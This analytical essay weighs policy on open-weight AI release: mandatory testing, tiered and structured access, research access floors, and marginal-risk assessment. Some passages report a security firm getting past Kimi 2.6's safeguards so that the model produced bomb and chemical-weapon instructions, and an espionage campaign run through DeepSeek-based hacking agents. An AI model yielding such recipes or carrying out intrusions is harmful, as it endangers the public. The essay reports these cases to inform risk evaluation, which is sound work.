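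He argues that reviews can't be enforced unless the government can ban models that fail them. Otherwise, a developer could receive a damning report and publish the weights the next day. The report would still be useful to customers and defenders, but it would not prevent the release, which is the only point at which anyone can fully control the weights.

Testing an open model is useful if the testers first remove its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The regulator then learns before release whether the stripped version is dangerous, and the developer can publish the model if it isn't. This answers the common objection that testing is pointless because attackers will strip out the safeguards. MacCarthy replies to the same objection that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. That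 reply is weak because it doesn't help a regulator decide whether a particular download is safe.

MacCarthy also argues that a ban could be enforced, because most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud company's servers, and American law can reach both. He admits that it can't easily reach foreign companies and servers, and wants the United States to seek China's cooperation and make access to the American market depend on passing the tests. Amodei says that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too.

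Even with a power to ban models, the tests have to be hard to game. The blogger thezvi supports mandatory testing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but points out that the major companies already test their models. He doubts that tests or audits will constrain a company that follows only the letter of the rules.

### Tiers in place of a single line

A ban lets a regulator only allow or prohibit a model's release, but many models will fall between clearly safe and clearly dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* (July 2025; preprint February 2026), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes several forms of release. Özcan and colleagues describe four outcomes.

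| Outcome | Who can use the model, and how | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone can download it | Most systems, where evidence shows that developers and society can manage the risks |
| Verified access | Credentialed researchers can download it if they meet security standards | A frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value |
| Sandbox | Researchers and developers can experiment in an isolated environment, without the raw weights | A download would be too risky, but limited use would not |
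| No release | Nobody gets the weights | The developer cannot show that any form of release is safe |

Verified access is modeled on medical research, where scientists must apply to UK Biobank for genetic and health records. Under the proposal, researchers would apply for model weights in a similar way. Sandboxes could serve a broader group than verified downloads, because their users never hold the weights. The developer would be expected to pay for much of this infrastructure as part of its commitment to openness.

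Evidence about specific threats should decide a model's tier. Özcan and colleagues recommend safety cases, a method that the UK AI Security Institute has developed. In a safety case, a developer makes a precise claim, supports it with evidence and explains why the evidence is sufficient. For example, a developer might claim that its model gives a trained biologist no significant help in making a pathogen. It could support the claim with trials in which biologists used a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. It would then have to explain why the trials would have detected any significant help.

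A model can also change tiers after its first assessment. New evidence of dangerous abilities would be a reason to tighten access, although this can't recover weights that are already public. Better ways to trace copies could justify opening a model further. So could better defences, such as stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would make the same model less dangerous.

Under the proposal, national AI safety institutes would develop the risk thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity and chemical weapons. Governments could pair the institutes with security agencies so that evaluators could use classified information. Developers would assess their models against these standards before release. Özcan and colleagues expect the system to range from voluntary standards to binding law, and do not name one body with the final say over a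 disputed model.

That is a serious gap, and so is the absence of numerical thresholds. Without them, two institutes that disagreed as the National Academies and RAND did could put the same model in different tiers. The proposal still improves on letting each company decide alone. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. Özcan and colleagues also criticise OpenAI for judging gpt-oss against models already available, because that baseline keeps changing. If every developer may add a little risk to what its rivals have published, a series of individually acceptable releases could raise the risk to a level that nobody would have approved at the start. A fixed limit on danger would prevent this, though someone would have to choose it.

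Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may not qualify for any tier and that most of the world would then go without them. They see this as a natural result of taking the risks seriously.

### The charge that closed developers gain

Anthropic makes its money by selling access to models whose weights it keeps private. Free alternatives threaten that business, and critics accuse the company of presenting its commercial interest as a concern for national security. They argue that compulsory testing would burden small open-weight developers most, since a large company can absorb the cost. The investor David Sacks similarly complained that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American state offices that issue driving licences and are known for being slow. Kahn (2026) responded in Fortune that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

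Amodei replies that protection from competition has never been his goal, that closed models would face the same tests, and that small developers would be exempt. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that in November he again proposed rules that would apply only to frontier companies and would let regulators block releases. Mishcon de Reya calls the exemption the right structure and a genuine attempt to meet the objection, but does not think AI companies alone should set the thresholds.

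The reply works better for testing than for Amodei's other two measures. Action against distillation would directly protect Anthropic's products from imitation. Chip controls would slow the Chinese companies that publish most of the leading open-weight models, and so could reduce the supply of such models without a ban. Amodei gives security reasons for both, which may be good, but Anthropic would profit from the measures either way.

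There is some evidence that Anthropic will accept commercial losses for safety. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead. At the end of November, it paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed training its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This was less than two weeks after its stock market debut, when investors were watching closely. These decisions make it harder to dismiss its safety concerns as marketing, though a company can be sincere about its own models and still benefit from restrictions on other developers' models.

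In *An open letter to Dario*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) proposed a more expensive test of sincerity. He asked Amodei to back a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public, which he thought would slow the industry down. Anthropic would certainly lose money under such a law. But anyone who accepts the argument from irreversibility would have to oppose it, because any mistake about which models are safe to sell would become permanent. Refusing Gold's request would therefore be little evidence of Anthropic's motives.

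Some people who hold the view have no closed model to sell, including MacCarthy, an academic, and Özcan and her colleagues, who work for a think tank. Google and OpenAI sell closed models and still signed the letter defending open ones, so a company's business model does not reliably predict its position. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to have outsiders set the thresholds and run the tests, but it does not affect whether a published model could help someone start an epidemic.

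## The case for open release as the rule

People who want open release to be normal practice mostly agree that nobody can recall published weights, but they put the burden of proof on those who want to withhold a model. They think a developer should be free to publish a model unless somebody shows that this particular model is too dangerous. Some of their reasons are economic and would apply to any useful technology. Others concern power and trust, and are harder to answer.

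### The companies' letter of July 2026

The best-known recent statement of this view is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July 2026 published by Microsoft. Anthropic declined to sign it. The list of signatories has since grown to about 270 organisations.

The signatories first argue that open release gives start-ups, universities and public bodies access to advanced models, which they can build on without training their own or paying top prices for every task. A firm can use an expensive frontier model for hard problems and a small one for routine work. The signatories also expect competition to follow, because many organisations can adapt and sell the same models. Customers gain control over their own systems and depend less on one supplier.

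On security, the signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They add that more people examining a model will find more of its flaws, as happened with open-source software. They deny that closed models are safe by default, because outsiders may not notice when one fails, and because when an economy relies on a few providers, a failure at one of them can disrupt the whole economy.

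The July attack supports the defence argument, since Hugging Face needed an open model to investigate it. But a provider could also have met that need by loosening its filters for vetted defenders. The comparison with open-source software is weaker. Maintainers publish fixes for software flaws, and users install them. If someone finds a prompt that gets weapons advice out of an open-weight model, the developer can fix the next version, but an attacker can keep the old one.

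The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They ask American policymakers to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They defend distillation as an ordinary technique but accept that unlawful copying from closed models needs targeted legal remedies. Their position on this point is closer to Amodei's than the public quarrel suggested.

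They do not explain when a restriction would stop being premature. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard could work for an image generator, where abuse builds up case by case and regulators can respond, but it works badly for biology, where the first demonstrated harm might be an epidemic.

### The benefits, with their limits

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) had already made the economic case more carefully, identifying five benefits and considering what might reduce each one.

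| Benefit | How open weights produce it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| More say over how models behave | Users can change a model's rules instead of accepting one company's | Users can also remove its refusals |
| Innovation | Firms can adapt a model to private data or a neglected language | Open developers rarely see the user feedback that closed developers learn from |
| Science | Researchers can inspect a model and keep using the same version | Some studies also need the training data, which few developers publish |
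| Transparency | Auditors and journalists can examine the model | Weights do not show where the data came from or whom the model later harms |
| Competition and variety | Firms avoid the cost of training, and varied models are less likely to fail together | Chips and computing remain in few hands |

Open release can save others large training costs. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 rental prices, and anyone could download the trained models.

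The concern about variety comes from computer security. The Meltdown and Spectre flaws were so serious because so many computers used Intel or ARM processors. Open models can also create this problem. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* in April 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for more than half of the world's open-model downloads. Researchers also used it more than any other family as a base for smaller models. A flaw in Qwen could therefore turn up in products whose makers have never dealt with Alibaba.

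*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics wrote for the state's governor, links open models to benefits for innovation, competition, privacy and science. But it also says they may be easier for malicious users to misuse.

### The signatories who sell chips and computing

Nvidia and AMD sell chips, and Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computing power. All four benefit from free models, because everyone who downloads one needs computing power to run it. Public money for start-ups' computing would also bring them more customers. The signatories also claim that open weights increase competition among chipmakers, which Kapoor and colleagues thought unlikely. The claim is more convincing for cloud services, since any cloud company can host an open model.

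This is a fair reason to distrust the letter's economic forecasts, but it does not explain why OpenAI and many of the others signed. DoorDash and Spotify mainly buy AI. They would also profit from cheap models that are easy to replace, but so would most of the public. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, also signed. Most of Kapoor's co-authors worked at universities or non-profits, though a few worked for companies with a stake in openness, including Meta and Hugging Face.

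Companies that train models can have a financial reason to close them. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reported in April 2026 that Alibaba and Z.ai were offering new models only as hosted services because they needed revenue. Free downloads had won them users around the world but had not covered the cost of the chips. Each side also accuses the other of self-interest. China Daily's *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), an opinion piece in Chinese state media, accused closed developers of it in its headline.

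### Power over access

A company that hosts a model decides who may use it, what they pay and which requests it refuses. These are ordinary business decisions while the model is one product among many. If schools, newsrooms and government offices come to depend on it, the same decisions shape public life. A government that wants to influence all those users then needs to pressure only one company.

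*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which weighs the risks of openness as well as its benefits, gives an economic and a political argument for open release. If other developers can build freely on a model, the profits from AI need not all go to a handful of large companies. The leading AI companies are also unelected and mainly serve themselves and their shareholders. Emad Mostaque gave this reason for publishing Stable Diffusion when he ran Stability AI, objecting to "a centralized, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world".

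Open weights weaken the power of any one company hosting a model, because if it raises its price or refuses a legitimate use, another company can offer the same model on different terms. Thorbecke, who has no model to sell, calls open source an antidote to concentrated power and notes that university laboratories in developing countries and Singapore's government use Qwen.

But those users control only the versions they hold. They had no say in Alibaba's decision to keep its newer flagship models closed, and few of them could afford to train a replacement. Open release spreads control over existing models much more than control over future ones, which still depends on money and chips.

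### Checking what a developer claims

Suppose a company claims that its model treats job applicants of different ethnic groups equally. An outsider with hosted access can test this by sending in thousands of invented applications, but must trust that the company serves the same version to employers and won't change it the week after. If the model can be downloaded, the tester can examine the exact file and publish its checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An employer can compare that checksum with the one for its own copy to confirm that the test applies to the model it uses.

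This matters most in regulated industries. Cynthia Siantar of Dyna.AI told Fortune (2025) that models used in fields like finance must be auditable, and that open-source models do well there.

With de facto white-box access, outsiders could run many of the same checks on a model as they could with their own copy, so advocates who claim that verification requires a copy overstate the case. However, testers would still need permission from the company they are examining, and would have to trust it to run their code on the right model.

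Publishing weights makes checks possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns against confusing openness with transparency. Open developers have so far disclosed more than closed ones, according to the report, but nothing obliges them to. China's leading companies, for example, publish many open models but very few safety tests.

### Access that a provider can take away

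In 2026 Anthropic briefly curtailed access to some of its frontier models after the American government asked it to suspend their use by foreign nationals, according to Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*. The request was based on customers' nationality, so good conduct did not protect them. A company in Berlin or Nairobi that had built its product on those models had reason to wonder whether access would be curtailed again.

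Z.ai (also known as Zhipu and Knowledge Atlas) used the episode to promote openness. It said in June that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment" (Fortune, 2026). Its founder, Tang Jie, then told staff that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than technological barriers. Z.ai had not always followed these principles itself, having released GLM-5-Turbo as a closed product that spring.

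Business Standard noted that China's government was considering its own limits on foreign access to the country's best open models. Such limits could block future downloads but could not disable copies that foreigners already had. For people outside the United States and China, this may be the best argument for open weights, because it doesn't require them to trust either government.

Closed models can also become worse for customers without any political dispute. A speaker quoted by Fortune (2025) warned that providers can raise prices or change how a model performs, and that customers have "no pushback on that". He still thought closed models might suit a company that was only experimenting.

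A downloaded copy gives only partial independence, because it gets no improvements and needs chips, which governments can also restrict. More seriously, the power to cut people off also let Anthropic ban accounts whose owners might have been developing biological weapons. A developer cannot give everyone else permanent access to published weights and still be able to withdraw them from terrorists. People will tend to favour open release if they mainly fear governments and large companies, and to oppose it if they mainly fear small groups of attackers. Evidence about particular models can narrow this disagreement, but part of the disagreement is about whom to trust.

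### Who should have to prove their case

Restrictions burden many people immediately, while the harm they are meant to prevent is usually a prediction. Advocates of openness conclude that anyone who wants a restriction should have to provide evidence for it. They can cite Kapoor and colleagues, who found in 2024 that existing research was not enough to establish how much risk open models added in most of the areas they examined.

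That finding supports only a modest conclusion. Kapoor and colleagues also wrote that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. They added that their method could not settle release decisions by itself, because it did not weigh benefits against risks or cover unknown dangers. Weak evidence about the models of 2024 also doesn't show that much stronger models are safe.

The invented figures from the case for withholding show why the burden of proof matters. With those figures, waiting pays if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.3%, the point at which the harm avoided equals the cost of the delay:

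0.5 × 0.003 × $100 billion = $150 million

Nobody can reliably tell whether the chance of a new kind of attack is 0.1% or 1%, so whoever has the burden of proof will often fail to meet it. The model will then stay closed if the developer had to prove it safe, or be published if critics had to prove it dangerous.

Before release, only the developer has the model, so critics cannot produce evidence that it is dangerous. Putting the burden of proof on them is therefore fair only if someone independent can test capable models before publication. Anyone who wants openness to be the rule, with exceptions based on evidence, has good reason to support the mandatory tests that Amodei proposed.

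### Opposing every limit, or only blanket bans

Few people oppose every limit, although Jake Gold came close when he proposed making publication compulsory.

Opposition to banning open models as a category is far more common. Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote that the world needs both closed and open frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). Amodei also opposes such a ban, so the disagreement is over whether a regulator should be able to stop the release of a particular model that fails its tests. Amodei and MacCarthy think it should. The companies' letter does not address the question, though its insistence on demonstrated harm suggests that many signatories would oppose giving a regulator that power.

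Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, takes the danger seriously and still favours openness. In November 2026 he warned that AI's cyber and biological abilities would become strong enough to cause real harm, according to BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026). He said all Chinese and open-source AI companies had to treat this seriously, but argued that China's open approach could also strengthen defences. Inc. Russia reports that he favours a mixture of open and closed models.

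Tencent tried to act on this view with Hy4, its new flagship model. The company said it had removed the model's hacking abilities while keeping those useful for defence, and promised to publish its cyber and biological safety evaluations along with the weights. It considered the biological risk low because Hy4 could not turn basic knowledge into practical laboratory instructions.

Yao acknowledged the limits of this method in a conversation in Hong Kong, which OhmyNews' *과학자를 위해 깔린 레드카펫, AI 버블시대 중국의 질문* dates to 7 November. Yicai's *张亚勤追问大模型护城河，姚顺雨：壁垒在产品层* (2026) reports his view that attack and defence cannot be fully separated, because a model may learn to attack simply by getting better at reasoning and code. The boundary may be even harder to draw in biology. He therefore wanted developers to choose training data carefully, test models before release and then watch for harmful use. Tencent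 cannot watch for misuse once people run Hy4 on their own machines.

Yao also gave practical reasons for openness, saying that a company behind its rivals can attract developers by publishing weights and that shared knowledge helps the whole field advance. The first reason no longer applies once a company takes the lead. When an audience member asked whether Tencent would keep publishing its models if they became the best in the world, he did not answer directly.

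## The case for and against guaranteed minimum access

A third view is that developers may withhold dangerous weights, but must then guarantee a minimum of access to those who had a good use for them. One argument for this is fairness, since a university group or a small hospital did nothing to create the danger but bears much of the burden of the restriction. The other is safety, because developers often keep selling a model after withholding its weights, and outsiders who can't study the model can't find its faults.

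### Structured access

The practical side of this view comes largely from Toby Shevlane, who in 2022 defined structured access as a "controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The provider designs the interaction to prevent users from doing harm with the system or escaping the rules by altering or copying it. Similarly, a rare-books library lets readers study a manuscript closely, but only at a desk, under supervision, and without taking it home.

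GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a short version of Shevlane's argument, presents structured access as a middle way between open release and keeping a model private. When it appeared, developers had not shared many of the previous year's most capable models at all, so structured access looked like a gain, though it looks like a loss to someone who expected to download the model. Much of the disagreement over guaranteed minimum access comes from people using different baselines.

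Shevlane described how a developer could share a model without publishing it. An access floor adds a duty to do so.

### Who needs access, and how much

Supporters give several reasons for that duty, and the reasons don't all lead to the same floor.

One argument for guaranteed access is that outsiders should check a developer's safety claims. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists this as a benefit of open weights, since outsiders can look for bugs, biases and gaps between what a developer claims and how its model behaves. Once the developer withholds the weights, they need its help to do the same work in full. Bucknall and Trager cite a 2023 survey of experts in AI companies, universities and civil society in which 98% supported risk assessments, tests for dangerous abilities and outside audits. A few dozen competent teams could do most of this checking. They would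 need deep access for a limited time, sometimes to versions without safeguards, and the freedom to publish their findings.

Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers published between 2020 and April 2023. Of the 37 from companies, 26 studied in-house models, compared with only one of the 18 from universities. Ten of the university papers relied on open models. The sample is small and old, but it suggests that academic safety researchers will struggle to study anything more capable than the best open model unless they get access to closed ones. Seven of the 12 researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed, all academics, said that access largely decided which projects they took on.

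Information about a model can matter as much as access to it. Bucknall and Trager mention an author who assumed that a model had been trained on human feedback and used this to explain its odd behaviour. After publication, the author learned that it had not been.

Scientists who use models as tools have simpler needs. Particle theorists, for example, need affordable use of a strong model but not access to its activations. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by roughly six months to a year, and warns that institutions that confine physicists to open models will put them at a disadvantage. Use of a strong model would not be enough for some researchers who publish results about models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that developers of closed models generally disclose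 too little for reliable comparisons between models, so a good reported score is not enough reason to choose a closed model over an open one.

Start-ups and small firms argue for guaranteed access on grounds of fair competition. They would gain most from a promise of stable versions, prices and terms. But if the guaranteed minimum were access to a hosted model, there would still be only one seller. Open models can be offered by competing hosts, which pushes their price towards the cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*.

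Public bodies and poorer countries often want to control AI models as well as use them. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that more and more countries want a say in how people build, deploy and govern AI within their borders. The blog post *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national model projects that started wholly or partly from the weights of the French company Mistral, including Denmark's, Bulgaria's and Poland's. Fine-tuning through an API would have left the finished models on Mistral's servers. Universities in poorer countries may be easier to help. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says they often depend on older models or restricted free versions, so a subsidised account would be an improvement.

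| Reason for a floor | Who benefits | The least that would serve them |
|---|---|---|
| Checking safety claims | A small number of evaluators and independent researchers | Deep but temporary access, with freedom to publish |
| Research on models | Academic AI researchers | Fixed versions, facts about training and, for some work, internals |
| Research with models | Scientists in any field | Affordable use of a strong hosted model |
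| Fair competition | Start-ups and small firms | Stable versions, prices and terms for years |
| National and public control | Public bodies, smaller and poorer countries | Weights, even those of a weaker model |

A law that promised "access" without specifying which of these kinds it meant would probably deliver the cheapest, a discounted API. That would satisfy physicists but do nothing for Bulgaria's model builders. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) offers them a better option, withholding only the top tier of models and preserving the benefits of openness in the two tiers below.

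### What NTIA recommended, and what came of it

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, came close to this third position. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at the time or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence on particular risks, compare it with thresholds, and consider acting when a risk crossed one. Possible responses included requiring licences before release and allowing the public to use a model only in hosted form.

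NTIA also wanted the government to enable independent researchers to study certain closed models, mainly to help with forecasting. Open models will probably be able to do later what the best closed models can do now, so people who study the closed models early can give warning before anyone can download the same abilities. NTIA called the lag between closed and open models the "policymaking runway". If the physicists' rule of thumb is right, the runway lasts six months to a year, which leaves little time for a study, a report and a new regulation.

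American policy followed the advice on weights, at least at first. A January 2025 export rule covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the Commerce Department's explanation that the benefits of publishing open-weight models without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the whole rule.

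Monitoring and research access did worse. President Trump had already revoked the executive order that called for NTIA's report. The government's AI testing centre, which NTIA expected to test leading models, shifted its focus towards national security in 2025. RUSI reports that the centre's new tasks included looking for security weaknesses and hidden behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. Independent researchers got no federal right to study closed models.

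In June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, Anthropic found screening users so complicated that it took both models offline for everyone. Soon afterwards, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6. A guaranteed minimum that consists only of hosted access is therefore worth least to people abroad, because the provider's government can override the provider's promises to them.

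### Theft and distillation

Developers worry that giving researchers access will help someone copy the model. Bucknall and Trager think this is reasonable. They say that anyone with comprehensive access to a model's activations can approximate its weights without much difficulty, and that ordinary outputs can be enough to train a cheap imitation. They note that even a model's size can be sensitive, because it gives rivals a target.

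But people can distil a model without special researcher access. RUSI recounts that when OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek might have copied its models, the suspected method was mass querying through the API that OpenAI sells to customers. Giving access to a few hundred named researchers, with query limits, would add little to the risk the company already accepts by selling API access.

The objection is stronger against deeper access. The usual reply is to offer remote access to internals, limited to what each project requires. RUSI similarly wants protections that fit the kind of access rather than blanket restrictions. Nobody knows how well such limits would stop a determined thief. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how different kinds of access affect model theft as an open research question.

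### Cost, liability and property

Simple access is cheap. Giving each of a thousand researchers the $1,000 in API credits that Anthropic typically gave in 2025 would cost $1 million at list price, and less in actual computing. A secure interface to a model's internals would cost much more. When apc shared Shevlane's argument on the Alignment Forum, a reader pointed out in reply that good research tools are hard to build and take still more work to open to the public, and suggested shared or public investment.

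*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* reports that the American National Deep Inference Fabric and its European counterpart give researchers free access to the internals of widely used open models. Governments could follow this precedent and pay for similar access to closed models, though developers would have to trust the arrangement enough to take part. A minimum-access requirement could also exempt small developers, who would find the cost hardest to bear.

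Developers may fear being held liable for granting access if a researcher who fine-tunes a model to test it produces something harmful and loses control of it. The law that guarantees access could settle this by making researchers liable for anything they do in breach of its terms. Developers may also fear the findings themselves, since a report of a defect is useful evidence in a later lawsuit. That fear deserves less sympathy, because a company that learns of a dangerous defect and ignores it should be worse off in court.

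Bucknall and Trager warn that developers may face considerable legal barriers to sharing information about training data. They describe one intermediate kind of access, in which researchers can make a limited number of queries to find out whether a given passage was in the data.

Some companies will object on principle, because they have spent heavily on a model and guaranteed minimum access would force them to open it to people they did not choose. NTIA itself cautioned that compulsory disclosure could be intrusive and expose proprietary information. But the requirement takes less from developers than it may seem to, because they keep the weights, customers and profits, much as an aircraft maker keeps its designs and business after an inspection.

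Governments could also offer companies something in return for access instead of compelling it. AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security threats, including distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes that companies using this protection would, in return, publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. Congress could also ask for research access in exchange for the same protection. The weakness of any such bargain is that it wouldn't bind companies that don't want the protection.

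### Leaks by approved researchers

In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. RUSI cites this as an example of accidental exposure. It is a strong argument against sending weights to many people, however carefully they are vetted.

The risk of unauthorized access is a much weaker argument against hosted access. If a researcher's password leaks, the provider can cancel it, check the logs and carry on. RUSI also worries about accounts that stay active after a project ends, but a provider can give every account an end date.

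The objection therefore applies mainly to gated weights, which is a problem because national model projects need weights. A guaranteed minimum probably can't give those projects the weights of a model dangerous enough to withhold. It can only cover models that are safe enough to publish anyway.

### Deciding who counts as a researcher

A strict definition of "researcher" favours well-known universities. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends privileged access for academics but warns that it could entrench inequalities between institutions. Solaiman and colleagues add that a developer that favours certain fields when granting access may miss contributions that nobody foresaw. A loose definition would give access to competitors or attackers who have university email addresses.

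Bucknall and Trager would set different levels of access instead of relying on a single definition of a researcher. Many people would get shallow access, and developers would reserve sensitive access for researchers who had earned more trust. A board independent of the company's own research could decide case by case, and would grant only the access each project required. Bucknall and Trager admit that somebody would still have to decide what counts as research and who belongs in which group. But a mistake about shallow access would do little harm, so the hard decisions would concern perhaps a few hundred people rather than every academic in the world.

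### Depending on the company under study

Advocates of openness have a different complaint, that vetted access makes critics depend on the firms they criticise. Researchers who hope to renew their access have a reason to soften their criticism, so a company can benefit without censoring anyone.

Bucknall and Trager's proposal could make researchers dependent on developers. Developers would share sensitive information only with the most trusted researchers, who would have to promise not to pass it on. Bucknall and Trager accept that this could limit what the researchers publish. Even the study of access depends partly on the companies. RUSI produced its framework with Google's support and after workshops that included AI developers. That doesn't make the framework wrong, but it suggests that few people in this field are fully independent of the companies.

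Some people could never use a vetted programme. An activist in hiding, for example, can't safely give their name and institution to a company that a government might pressure. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, presents open weights as the only thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism.

A binding guarantee would make researchers much less dependent on the company whose models they study. If an outside body admitted researchers and only that body could expel them, the company could no longer punish an unwelcome finding by closing an account, though it would still run the servers.

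Open weights don't make anyone fully independent either. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) notes that a developer may keep its next version proprietary or attach a stricter licence to it. *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*, from CFG, the think tank behind *Beyond the Binary*, warns that Europeans would replace one dependency with another if they adopted Chinese open models uncritically.

### Whether a floor would encourage companies to close models

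A guaranteed minimum might also give companies an excuse to keep their models closed. A developer that wants to offer its best model only through its own cloud service could set up a programme for researchers and point to it whenever anyone complained. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar practice, "open-washing", in which companies advertise models as open while keeping control of them.

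There is little evidence on whether guaranteeing researchers a minimum of access would give companies an excuse to close their models. Alibaba and Meta both withheld flagship models when researchers had no such guarantee, and the Manhattan Institute says that the leading American developers don't publish even their older models. For models that would have stayed closed anyway, the guarantee can only add access.

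A duty to give researchers access could even encourage companies to publish model weights if it applied only to withheld models, because publishing would avoid the cost of complying. Suppose the research interface and its staff cost $5 million a year. That expense would matter little to a company that earned billions from a closed flagship model. But a company that earned little from hosting a mid-range model, and was only mildly inclined to withhold it, might decide to publish.

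The political risk of guaranteeing minimum access is more serious than the cost. Academics are among the most credible defenders of open weights, and a good guarantee would give many of them what they need, leaving them less reason to oppose restrictions. Start-ups and national model projects would get less from the guarantee and would lose their best allies in the next dispute over a release. A regulator would also find it easier to block a release if researchers were sure of access. The safest course is to decide whether to withhold a model separately from whether to guarantee access, so that anyone who wants to withhold it has to justify doing so as if no guarantee existed.

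## How much harm and how much protection an open release adds

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. It can be small even when the model is dangerous. For example, an attacker who owns a textbook on growing cells in a dish gains little from a chatbot that explains the same thing. The protection a release adds should be measured the same way, because a new model doesn't further protect people who already had something as good.

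In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues published a method for estimating marginal risk, adapted from threat analysis in computer security. The estimate depends heavily on the baseline, meaning whatever the analyst compares the release with. The baseline can be the world as it stands, including the models people can already download, or the same model offered only through an API. In the second case, the analyst has to check how well the API's safeguards work before counting them in the closed version's favour.

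Many alarming results don't measure marginal risk. The security company Mindgard got past the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, and CBS News reports that the model then produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. This is good evidence that the safeguards were weak, but showing added harm would also require checking whether the recipes were correct and whether the same person could have found them online or got them from another model. Most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison of this kind, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

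### Six steps and a cyber example

Kapoor and colleagues tried their six-step method on automated vulnerability detection, which uses software to find security flaws in other software.

| Step | What the analyst must establish | Their answer for automated flaw-finding in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would attack, how, and with what resources | Individual hackers, small groups or states looking for flaws to exploit |
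| Existing risk | How serious the threat is without open models | Serious: an attacker needs one flaw, a defender must cover them all, and free tools already help attackers |
| Existing defences | What already limits the damage | Several layers of security, defenders' own scans, and payments to people who report flaws |
| Added risk | What open models change | No known case of attackers succeeding with one; providers of closed models would also struggle to tell an attacker's search from a defender's |
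| Ease of defence | How readily defenders can adapt | Fairly readily, since they can use the same models to find and repair flaws first |
| Assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in them, and stronger models do not upset the balance |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models let unskilled people make them and let users fine-tune a model to depict a particular person. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, which makes it infeasible to stop their spread.

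Anyone using the method must also say which threat they mean. Finding software flaws and writing malware are both cyber risks, but they need separate analyses. Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers often lump the two together. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete.

### Attackers with a DeepSeek model

The 2024 findings on added risk are out of date. On 29 October 2026 CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese-linked espionage group, which it calls Vapor Panda, had attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies.

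The group used ARTEX, a program that gives language models hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several AI agents. It ran mostly on DeepSeek, supplemented by a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). A human operator gave the agents instructions at decision points.

It is less clear how many of the attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers had been active inside nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the company also told the news site CyberScoop that the hackers had compromised about 140, but that count includes intrusions in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence.

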